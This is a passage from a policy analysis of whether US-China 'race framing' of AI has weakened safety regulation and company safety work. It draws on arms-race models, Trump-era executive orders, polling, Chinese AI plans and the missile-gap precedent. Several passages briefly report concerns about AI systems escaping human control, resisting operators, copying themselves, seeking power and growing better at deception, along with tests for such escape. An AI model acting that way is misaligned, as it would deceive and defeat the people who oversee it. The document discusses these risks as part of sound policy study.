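Most of the models also leave out theft. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage for later work, noting that Soviet spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. They also assume that states are already in the race with fixed budgets, although most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons. Race framing might persuade a government to enter a race or spend more on it, and a model with fixed competitors and budgets would leave out both effects.

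The basic model's most important omission may be disagreement about the danger. It assumes that everyone knows how likely a given level of safety is to prevent disaster. If the follower instead underestimates every risk of disaster by a fifth, and the leader knows this, the leader cuts safety because the follower is more willing to gamble. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.35, which is almost as harmful as raising enmity to 0.9. Persuading Chinese officials that the danger is real could therefore reduce the risk about as much as making them less hostile.

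None of these models measures enmity between the United States and China. A rise in enmity from 0.5 to 0.9 is an assumption, and so is the claim that race framing would cause it. To measure enmity, researchers would need to know how officials in each country compare a rival's victory with a disaster that harms everyone. They would then need to learn whether race framing changes that comparison, and whether these officials can affect how carefully laboratories work. A real lead is also hard to convert into the model's units, since nobody knows how many months of progress correspond to a lead of 0.3.

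## Whether the framing has cut safety work and safety rules

On 21 May 2026, Donald Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The draft invited AI companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models so that officials could test them for security risks. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

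Critics of race framing predict this kind of decision, but a president can cite China for a decision he would have made anyway. To show that the framing led a president to cut a safety rule, critics need evidence that the rule would have survived if nobody had mentioned the race.

### An order postponed and then signed

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gives a different explanation for the postponement. A source familiar with the discussions said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that his adviser David Sacks hated the order too. The source said only "doomers", a dismissive word for people who fear an AI catastrophe, wanted the order. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI spoke with Trump in the day before the planned signing.

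Some objections to the draft had little to do with China. One person in the industry asked why the Treasury would take a leading role in finding and fixing weaknesses in AI models, which other agencies usually do. Another worry was that companies sharing a model with the American government for up to 90 days before release might be unable to share it with allied governments that wanted to test it themselves.

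The source who spoke about Trump's motives was anonymous and plainly disliked the order, so the source's account is weak evidence. Trump's public explanation is not much stronger, because a president who dislikes regulation has good reason to say he is protecting the country's lead.

Trump signed an order on 2 June, twelve days later. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the postponed draft "nearly identical". The signed order, though, encourages companies to provide 30 days of early access, where earlier drafts had 90 (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). It also forbids anyone to interpret it as a licensing requirement (The Washington Times, 2026).

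The United States was still ahead of China in June, so fear of losing the lead explains both decisions only if the changes to the text satisfied Trump. In that case, the race argument led to at most a twelve-day delay, a cut in early access from 90 days to 30, and a guarantee against licensing. The shorter access could matter, for example if testers need two months to find out whether a model resists its operators. But dislike of regulation could have led to the same changes.

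The order also partly supports the case for a security approach. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a framework for checking the most advanced models for national security risks. An administration hostile to regulation accepted government testing when it concerned national security. The gain was small, though, because leading developers already let a government centre test their models voluntarily, and the order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, not every model that might escape control.

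### How companies use the argument

American technology companies used competition with China as an argument against regulation well before AGI became a concern in Washington. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that his notes for the hearing also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook would have opposed a break-up even without Chinese competition.

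*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the race with China to promote the policies they favor. Transformer's history draws on this research. The evidence includes advertisements, testimony, policy submissions, investments and the careers of officials. It shows who made the argument, what they wanted and whom they could reach, but it cannot show what officials would have done without hearing the argument.

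According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and cites the rivalry in every policy proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. According to Abiri, OpenAI also warned that state rules could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic, which has supported regulation, also asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

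The Action Plan gave the companies much of what they wanted. It called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster building and more government purchases of AI, and it discouraged state regulation. But several of Trump's AI officials had come from the same companies and investment firms that were lobbying him. They probably shared many of the companies' aims before reading the submissions, so the plan's similarity to them does not show that the China argument persuaded anyone.

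People on opposite sides of a dispute also use the race argument, so it cannot by itself explain which side wins. Nvidia said that the United States wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports to keep China from catching up. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a federal approach that supported the industry's expansion while limiting China's access to chips.

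Officials sometimes do not believe the race argument. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The argument may still do harm by making safety rules politically risky to support. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives criticised him for associating with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. A legislator who sees this may decide not to propose a rule. That would leave no vote or veto to study, so the public record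 could understate the framing's effect.

### Whether the argument for deregulation is sound

Abiri calls the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts its aim, national security, and examines three assumptions behind it:

- Moving faster gives a country a lasting lead.
- Regulation slows innovation a great deal.
- The lead is worth more to national security than the safeguards given up for it.

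Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Against the second, he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He compares AI regulation to the environmental standards that encouraged car makers to develop electric vehicles. Against the third, he argues that weaker oversight would make cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrolled AGI more likely.

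The shrinking gap supports Abiri's argument only if deregulation cannot preserve the lead. Defenders of racing could reply that a country with a 2 per cent lead has less time to spare than one with a 9 per cent lead. His comparison with cars also applies less well to safety tests that find nothing wrong, because these delay a product without improving it.

If Abiri is right, officials who weaken safety rules to beat China are making a mistake, but his legal and policy analysis does not measure how often the race argument leads officials to make it. He also thinks the belief that weaker rules help to beat China persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. That explanation partly favours the sceptics, since companies that dislike oversight would look for another argument against it if they could not use China.

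The AI industry can also oppose regulation with arguments that don't involve a foreign rival. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits. It identified 249 cases that fitted patterns of industry influence over regulation. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape were among the most common. These events took place outside the United States, however, so the mix of arguments in Washington may be different.

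### Rules that fell and rules that passed

California's SB 1047 would have been the first American law to require safety testing of powerful AI models before release. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their assembly members. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses.

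The campaign therefore failed to stop the bill in the legislature, and Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing it. He may have worried about China without making it his main objection. But AI companies are important to California's economy, so he had a reason to protect them even without a foreign rival.

The repeal of President Biden's AI order offers even less evidence that the race argument was decisive. Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 had proved Trump right, because Biden had restrained American companies without asking whether China would restrain its own. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, Trump's first in office, so the model could hardly have caused a decision already made by then. The administration did say that the order's requirements threatened American technological leadership, so a more general wish to stay ahead may have contributed.

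In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May, but it did not become law, even though the race argument was central to the campaign and Trump's party controlled both houses of Congress.

Several states then went further than the federal government. Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all passed even though opponents of state regulation had been warning about China for years. This is evidence that the race argument does not reliably block safety rules, although legislators may have weakened the rules to avoid seeming to help China.

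Opponents of regulation also have a great deal of money and access, so a legislator who votes against a safety rule may be more worried about their political spending than about China. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who reported lobbying the federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Some worked for supporters of regulation, and many worked on subjects other than safety. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it claimed would help China gain superiority in AI.

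### Trump's replies and the White House accord

In answering Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump again cited the lead over China. He also said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI, according to the New York Times article that Rendall and colleagues cite. That second reason for rejecting regulation would apply even if the United States had no rival.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

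In both May and September, Trump cited the lead over China and accepted a voluntary measure about two weeks later. Race framing did not prevent all action on safety, but it may have helped him refuse binding rules. If so, the harm could be considerable, because a company can ignore a voluntary measure just when a competitor is about to release a better model.

### Safety work inside the companies

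Race framing could also reduce safety work that no law requires. The most useful evidence would be several years of figures on how many safety staff each laboratory employs, how much computing power they receive and how long they have to test a finished model. No comparable figures for 2025 and 2026 appear to be public. Miles Brundage has described outside testing becoming shorter, but that does not show whether a company was worried about China or about an American competitor.

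Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026 is a better-documented case. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As in the arms-race models, the company's caution now depends on how far ahead it is.

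A "competitor" is more likely to be an American company than a Chinese one, because Anthropic's closest competitors include OpenAI and Google. A lead over China would not protect Anthropic from losing customers to either of them.

Amodei's concern about China does not explain the timing well either. He told Congress in July 2023 that an American pause would hand power to hostile countries. Two months later, Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy, which included the promise to pause. He already held this view when the company made the promise, so it cannot alone explain why the company dropped it. But Chinese laboratories became stronger in the meantime, so fear of China could still have contributed.

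The companies do not always put speed first. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training in 2026 after incidents involving its AI agents.

### Whether race framing changes public opinion

If the race argument persuaded voters to give up safety rules, politicians could lose votes by supporting them. The closest experimental test is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, told all participants in a survey of Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. It then randomly assigned some of them to read one of three short news articles:

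- The first urged the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior national security official.
- The second warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. They also said whether the country should cooperate with China, such as through common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

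The article that promoted the race barely changed either answer. The article with the Musk quotation reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The Hawking article also warned of war but had little effect, so the Musk article's effect may depend on the speaker or the wording. GovAI (2019) describes the sample as nationally representative but calls its findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

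The experiment's larger limitation for the dispute over race framing is that the comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning. GovAI therefore measured the effect of adding an argument to race framing, not the effect of the framing itself. It also asked about military spending and cooperation with China rather than rules for American companies. No published experiment appears to have varied race framing and measured support for domestic safety rules.

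Opinion polls suggest that the argument has not won over most voters. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when told that the US might lose its lead. A March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters had a similar result when the stated drawback was that American companies would become less competitive.

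Every respondent to the April poll faced the choice about China, so the poll cannot show how many would have supported stricter rules if the question had not mentioned China. To use invented figures, the argument might have reduced support from 75 to 55 per cent and still left a majority in favour.

Most Americans think it is important for the US to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 22 per cent thought leading the world in AI was not too important or not at all important.

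RAND concludes that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win. Its survey questions do not quite support this, since a person can think leadership is very important without believing that second place means defeat. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. It suggests that many of them want the technology's benefits more than they want to beat a rival.

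These results make it unlikely that politicians reject safety rules mainly because race framing has turned voters against such rules. The race argument could still persuade officials, or they could use it as a respectable reason for a decision that companies want and voters do not.

### Separating the framing from commercial competition

Senior officials in the Biden administration took the race very seriously, yet the administration issued the safeguards that Trump repealed. Axios reported in January 2025, as Transformer recounts, that these officials calculated every move to keep China from beating the United States to advanced AI. In his farewell address, Biden said both that AI needed safeguards and that America had to lead China in developing it.

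Two administrations used race framing and reached opposite conclusions about safety rules, so the framing does not by itself make a government deregulate. It may do so when a government already dislikes regulation or listens mainly to companies that want less of it. The two administrations differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show how large this effect is.

It may also be impossible to divide the blame neatly between race framing and commercial competition. Take again the case in which talk of China defeats a law that would have stopped companies from shortening their safety tests. Using invented numbers and the notation introduced earlier, with state rivalry present throughout, let the risk of catastrophe be

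R(1, 1, 1) = 10 per cent

with both race framing and commercial competition, and

R(0, 1, 1) = R(1, 1, 0) = R(0, 1, 0) = 6 per cent

if either or both are absent. Without the framing, the law passes and the companies have to test properly. Without commercial competition, they test properly without a law. Removing the framing lowers the risk by four percentage points, and so does removing the competition, but removing both still lowers it by only four. Each is responsible for the whole increase, in the sense that the increase would disappear without it.

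The framing can therefore be harmful even if profit is the companies' only reason to hurry. But critics have to show that it blocks rules that would have restrained the companies, and there is no clear case of this in the United States. The governor gave other reasons for vetoing SB 1047, the president who revoked Biden's order opposed regulation anyway, and the proposed ban on state rules failed despite the race argument.

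On this evidence, race framing has probably made binding federal rules somewhat harder to pass and voluntary ones weaker. Its effect on any particular rule is probably small, and for the June 2026 order it could be zero. The evidence that it has reduced safety work inside the companies is weaker, and commercial competition explains their known decisions at least as well. The framing's effect could be larger if it has discouraged legislators from proposing rules.

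## Whether China is racing and whether American framing pushes it to

Two countries that each want only to be safe can end up in an arms race, but do not always. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that the danger depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence, and on whether countries can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If overrunning a neighbour is easier than holding it off, a country gains by striking first. Neighbours can see that a country building a fortress plans to defend itself, but they have to guess why it is building tanks. Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

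| | Defence looks different from attack | Defence looks like attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | Very stable: countries can protect themselves without alarming others | Countries alarm each other, but all of them can still be safe |
| Attack has the advantage | Peaceful countries can recognise an aggressor, but have to react quickly | Most dangerous: everyone has reason to strike first, and nobody can prove they are peaceful |

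The most ambitious version of race framing puts AI in the bottom right-hand cell. In this view, superintelligence is a weapon that lets its owner defeat everyone else, and a rival's AI laboratories are part of an attempt to build it.

### Would AI favour the attacker?

Jervis thought nuclear weapons had much the same effect as a strong defence. No country can block a large nuclear attack, but a country that can fire back after being hit will destroy its attacker, so attacking makes no sense. AI would therefore favour attack between nuclear powers only if it removed the victim's ability to fire back.

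James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to disarm a nuclear power. He imagines several ways it might and looks for a counter to each. A state could protect its nuclear command system from hackers by disconnecting it from outside networks. If AI produced a perfect missile defence, the other side could smuggle in small nuclear devices, as criminals smuggle drugs. A general could choose a route of attack by tossing a coin, which no computer could predict without information it lacks. A disarming strike would also have to work the first time, with no realistic way to test it.

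North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If a country that poor can deter a superpower, a China without AGI could probably deter an American government that had it. Getting AGI first would still bring wealth and better weapons, but Fearon sees no reason for a panicked race or a pre-emptive attack.

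Some of the countermeasures Fearon suggests, such as disconnecting the command system or smuggling weapons abroad, would work only if a government saw the danger coming in time, and an intelligence explosion might leave it months instead of years. Fearon also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems. He questions whether anyone can usefully plan for a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

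Fearon takes no position on whether AI might escape human control. His argument weakens the case for racing but gives no reason to think that risk is smaller. He worries more that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons. Attackers may well have the advantage in that field, but such weapons would not help one government conquer another.

### Can anyone tell defensive AI from offensive AI?

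AI does much worse on Jervis's other condition. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear programmes need special facilities that outsiders can often see, whereas the military and civilian uses of AI often work in the same way. For example, a model that finds security flaws can help a bank repair its software or help a spy break into it. To find out what a data centre was for, an inspector would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets.

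Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring special hardware or watermarks. Until military AI is recognisable, a peaceful government will struggle to prove its intentions. Montgomery argued in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if defence and attack look different and neither has the advantage.

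If Fearon is right, AI belongs in the top right cell of the table, where rivals alarm each other but can all be safe. Officials who believe the race framing will act as though they were in the cell below. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect stability whether or not they are true, because a government may attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. The framing could therefore worsen the security dilemma even if the technology doesn't change.

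### What Beijing wants

China wants to be a leading AI power, and its 2017 plan set a target date for becoming one. Critics of race framing deny the narrower claim that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first in order to dominate everyone else.

Their best evidence comes from Chinese plans. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and ease the problems of an ageing population. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This commitment may be even weaker than it seems in English, because the Chinese term suggests AI with many uses more than AI that matches a human mind. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine,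 electricity and the internet, which made many countries richer without giving any of them permanent control over the rest.

A government with a secret AGI programme might also leave AGI out of its public plans, so the omission is only moderate evidence. Suppose someone thinks at first that Beijing is as likely as not to be racing to superintelligence. If a racing government would omit AGI from its main plan 40 per cent of the time, and a government that was not racing would omit it 90 per cent of the time, the chance that Beijing is racing falls from 50 per cent to

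0.4/(0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 31 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they show why the omission should shift opinion without settling the matter.

Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a large state-led AGI project would require. This is harder to fake than cautious wording in a plan. But Washington has not centralised computing power either, and American companies are still pushing towards AGI. The lack of centralisation is therefore good evidence that China has no such state-led project, but only weak evidence that the state isn't encouraging Chinese companies to race.

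Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. In July 2026 Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.AI), told employees that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint (2026). Zhipu has far less money than its American competitors. When Transformer compared it with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think AI will first need a body that can act in the physical world.

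Statements by senior officials suggest that China sees AI as a field of rivalry. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article describing AI as the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and, in the Journal's summary, as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Xi Jinping has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. Neither statement, as the Journal reports it, includes the idea that whoever gets superintelligence first wins for good. Chen runs a security ministry, so he has reason to describe technology in terms of enemies, but his article is more recent than either plan and may reflect a change of view.

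On this evidence, Beijing is competing hard and trying to catch up, but it has left the pursuit of AGI mostly to companies. The evidence fits less well with a state-led race for lasting dominance. It is unclear how much of this restraint is a choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason for China's restraint, it could end once Chinese laboratories get more advanced chips, regardless of how Americans frame the competition.

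### How careful China is

China's government has at least described the dangers of AI in strong terms, although defenders of racing have suggested that China would be the more reckless developer. China's cyberspace regulator warned in the 2025 version of its AI Safety Governance Framework that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, copy itself, seek power and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 version adds that AI is becoming better at deception. Xi told a conference in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control.

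Companies have been slower to act. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Journal that Chinese researchers do not share American researchers' culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. She added that they may see fewer dangerous things because their models are less advanced.

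By December 2026 this was changing. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model that included tests by independent evaluators, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its newest model, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed. Officials also announced plans for legislation covering AI systems from development onwards.

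A few published reports make it harder to argue that American caution is pointless because China has none, though they do not show that Chinese companies would delay a valuable model because of a bad test result. Thorbecke attributes the improvement to both domestic pressure and the debate abroad about whether AI could threaten humanity. If she is right about the debate abroad, foreign talk about AI does influence Chinese developers, and in this case it made them more careful.

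### Words, capabilities and acts

The race framing is self-fulfilling only if China changes course because of what Americans say. If China speeds up while Americans talk about a race, it may be reacting instead to a new American model or a new restriction on chips. China's ambition to lead in AI cannot be a product of the framing, because its 2017 plan set off American fears of losing a race.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, offers the most direct evidence. She was in Shanghai for an AI conference in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

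This remark fits the mechanism critics describe, in which American hawks weaken Chinese moderates. But it is a single remark, reported second-hand, and the speaker may have wanted an American visitor to repeat the complaint at home. The account includes no example of Beijing dropping a rule or raising a budget.

Beijing's next moves do not fit the prediction well. The AI+ Initiative, published in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan, left out AGI. The regulator's warning about AI competing with humanity for control followed in September. Both are a weak test, because officials had probably drafted much of them before July. But Beijing had about eight months to respond to Washington's language in the Five-Year Plan, and the plan still refers only to exploring paths to general AI. Beijing could have responded in secret, but the claim that the race framing is self-fulfilling would then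 rest on evidence nobody has seen.

The clearest case of China speeding up followed a new capability. The Journal reports that Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, a system that automatically finds security flaws, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Zhipu said in August 2026 that it had matched Mythos. Jervis's account explains this well, since Chinese officials could not assume that Americans would use such a tool only to repair their own software. They would have had the same reason to worry even if no American had called AI a race.

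China has also responded to American actions. Xi has pushed the country to build an AI industry independent of foreign suppliers. In July 2026 he criticised countries for stretching the idea of national security and putting their own security above others', which the Journal took to mean American chip controls. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Beijing was prepared to answer further restrictions in kind.

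The framing is partly to blame for these responses if it produced the restrictions. There is some reason to think it did, since senior Biden officials said they calculated every move to keep China from winning. But a government that didn't expect a final victory might still deny a military rival its best chips. The November 2026 rules also followed allegations, which China's foreign ministry called groundless, of Chinese spying involving the chipmaker Nvidia. And the Trump administration, which talks about winning more than its predecessor did, has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under licence. Race framing can lead to different chip policies, so its effect on China through chip controls depends on which version of the framing officials believe.

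Race framing may have undermined a recent safety proposal. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, he also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and that the United States should keep its chip controls. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War plan to hold back a rival. Amodei's statements about China and chip controls gave him grounds for that charge. But a country that is behind has little reason to welcome a slowdown, so the ministry might have rejected the proposal even with friendlier wording.

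Beijing's most visible diplomatic response has been to offer other countries an alternative to American leadership. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that at a 2025 summit in South Korea, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that would make AI a "public good". China launched it in July 2026 with 29 members. The United States leads a rival grouping, Pax Silica, which aims to secure AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* compares the two to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but notes that Kazakhstan belongs to both and that Singapore and Australia, which support Pax Silica, also cooperate with China on AI. The two groupings compete for influence, but neither requires its members to build AI faster.

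### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how a mistake about a rival can produce a real arms build-up. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Americans then came to believe, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles.

President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the missile gap because U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large Soviet missile force. But the planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and he did not want to reveal the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. That spring Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles. In September, satellite photographs confirmed that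 there was no gap.

Kennedy's government kept building, partly because the false belief had helped create budgets, contracts and military plans that remained after the facts came out. The Air Force also wanted a large force for its own reasons, and members of Congress wanted the work for their districts.

In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. The next year Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and historians think one of his motives was that the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its long-range force, and by about 1970 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

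A simple model shows how acting on such a belief can make it true. Suppose each country builds as many missiles as it thinks the other will have. The Soviet Union has 4, but the United States expects it to have 500 soon and builds 500 of its own. Soviet leaders see the American missiles and build 500 too. The American estimate is now correct, and an official who made it can claim to have been right all along.

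The precedent supports the critics' claim that wrongly framing a rivalry as a race can be dangerous. But the American missiles and the public proof of American superiority gave Moscow its clearest reasons to arm. For AI, this suggests watching whether race framing leads the United States to act in ways that would frighten a cautious government in Beijing. A secret state project to build superintelligence is much more likely to do that than a slogan in a policy document.

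The comparison also has limits. American leaders in the 1950s feared that they were behind, whereas Trump says the United States is ahead. Satellites eventually ended the argument by letting analysts count missiles. Nobody can count AI capabilities that way, so a false belief about them may last longer.

### Preventive attack and Taiwan

States have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival they feared was about to become much stronger. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would do this over AI. They cite, among other works, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND paper on preventive attack.

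Let b be the chance, in the attacker's opinion, that the rival's project will give it a decisive advantage. Let L be how bad that would be, q the chance that an attack stops the project, and K the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of nuclear war. An attack then seems worthwhile if

bqL > K.

Suppose L is 100, q is 50 per cent and K is 30. An attack is then worthwhile only if the attacker is more than 60 per cent sure that the rival's AI would be decisive. An official persuaded by Fearon might put the chance at 10 per cent and would not consider attacking, while one who believed the most ambitious version of race framing might put it at 80 per cent. If K is above 50, however, no belief about AI makes the attack worthwhile, because even certain defeat by the rival would not justify an attack that fails half the time. Between two nuclear powers K is likely to be very high, which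 is the best reason to think such a war improbable.

The risk of nuclear war does not always deter leaders. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States ran that risk rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby. Covert attacks, such as hacking or assassination, would also seem less risky than bombing a data centre. Mueller notes that the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible, which makes a threat of retaliation less convincing. He recommends that states also protect their projects and reassure their rivals, for example by sharing information or technology, so that rivals see more benefit in leaving the projects alone than in attacking them.

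A war over Taiwan is easier to imagine than a war over data centres, because China already claims the island. If American and Chinese officials came to believe that Taiwan's advanced chips would decide which country dominated the century, both countries would have more reason to fight over them. American controls on advanced chips could add to the danger, because China would have less to lose if a war stopped Taiwan's factories. AI could also make a crisis harder to judge. One side might enter it without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems, so both could expect to win.

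So far there is little sign that AI has changed Beijing's approach to Taiwan. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives Chinese state media's account of their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen. Xi raised Taiwan separately from AI and in familiar terms, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Public diplomacy would reveal little about military planning, but the dispute over Taiwan is much older than the AI race and would be dangerous without it.

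### The US-China dialogue

Events in September 2026 suggest that race framing does not block all cooperation between the US and China on AI. At talks in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents such as security threats, according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Later that week, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for this purpose and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments did not quite agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government announcing an "AI Dialogue".

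Trump still described AI as a race while he made this agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He explained why he did not want to share more: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is direct evidence that a wish to stay ahead limits what he will share, but a president who wanted to protect a lead without thinking AI would produce a final winner might have said the same.

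Two months later the results were modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

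No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By 28 November neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Nobody has publicly defined a "major" operation or said what the human has to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders might come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. The new promise expands on Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

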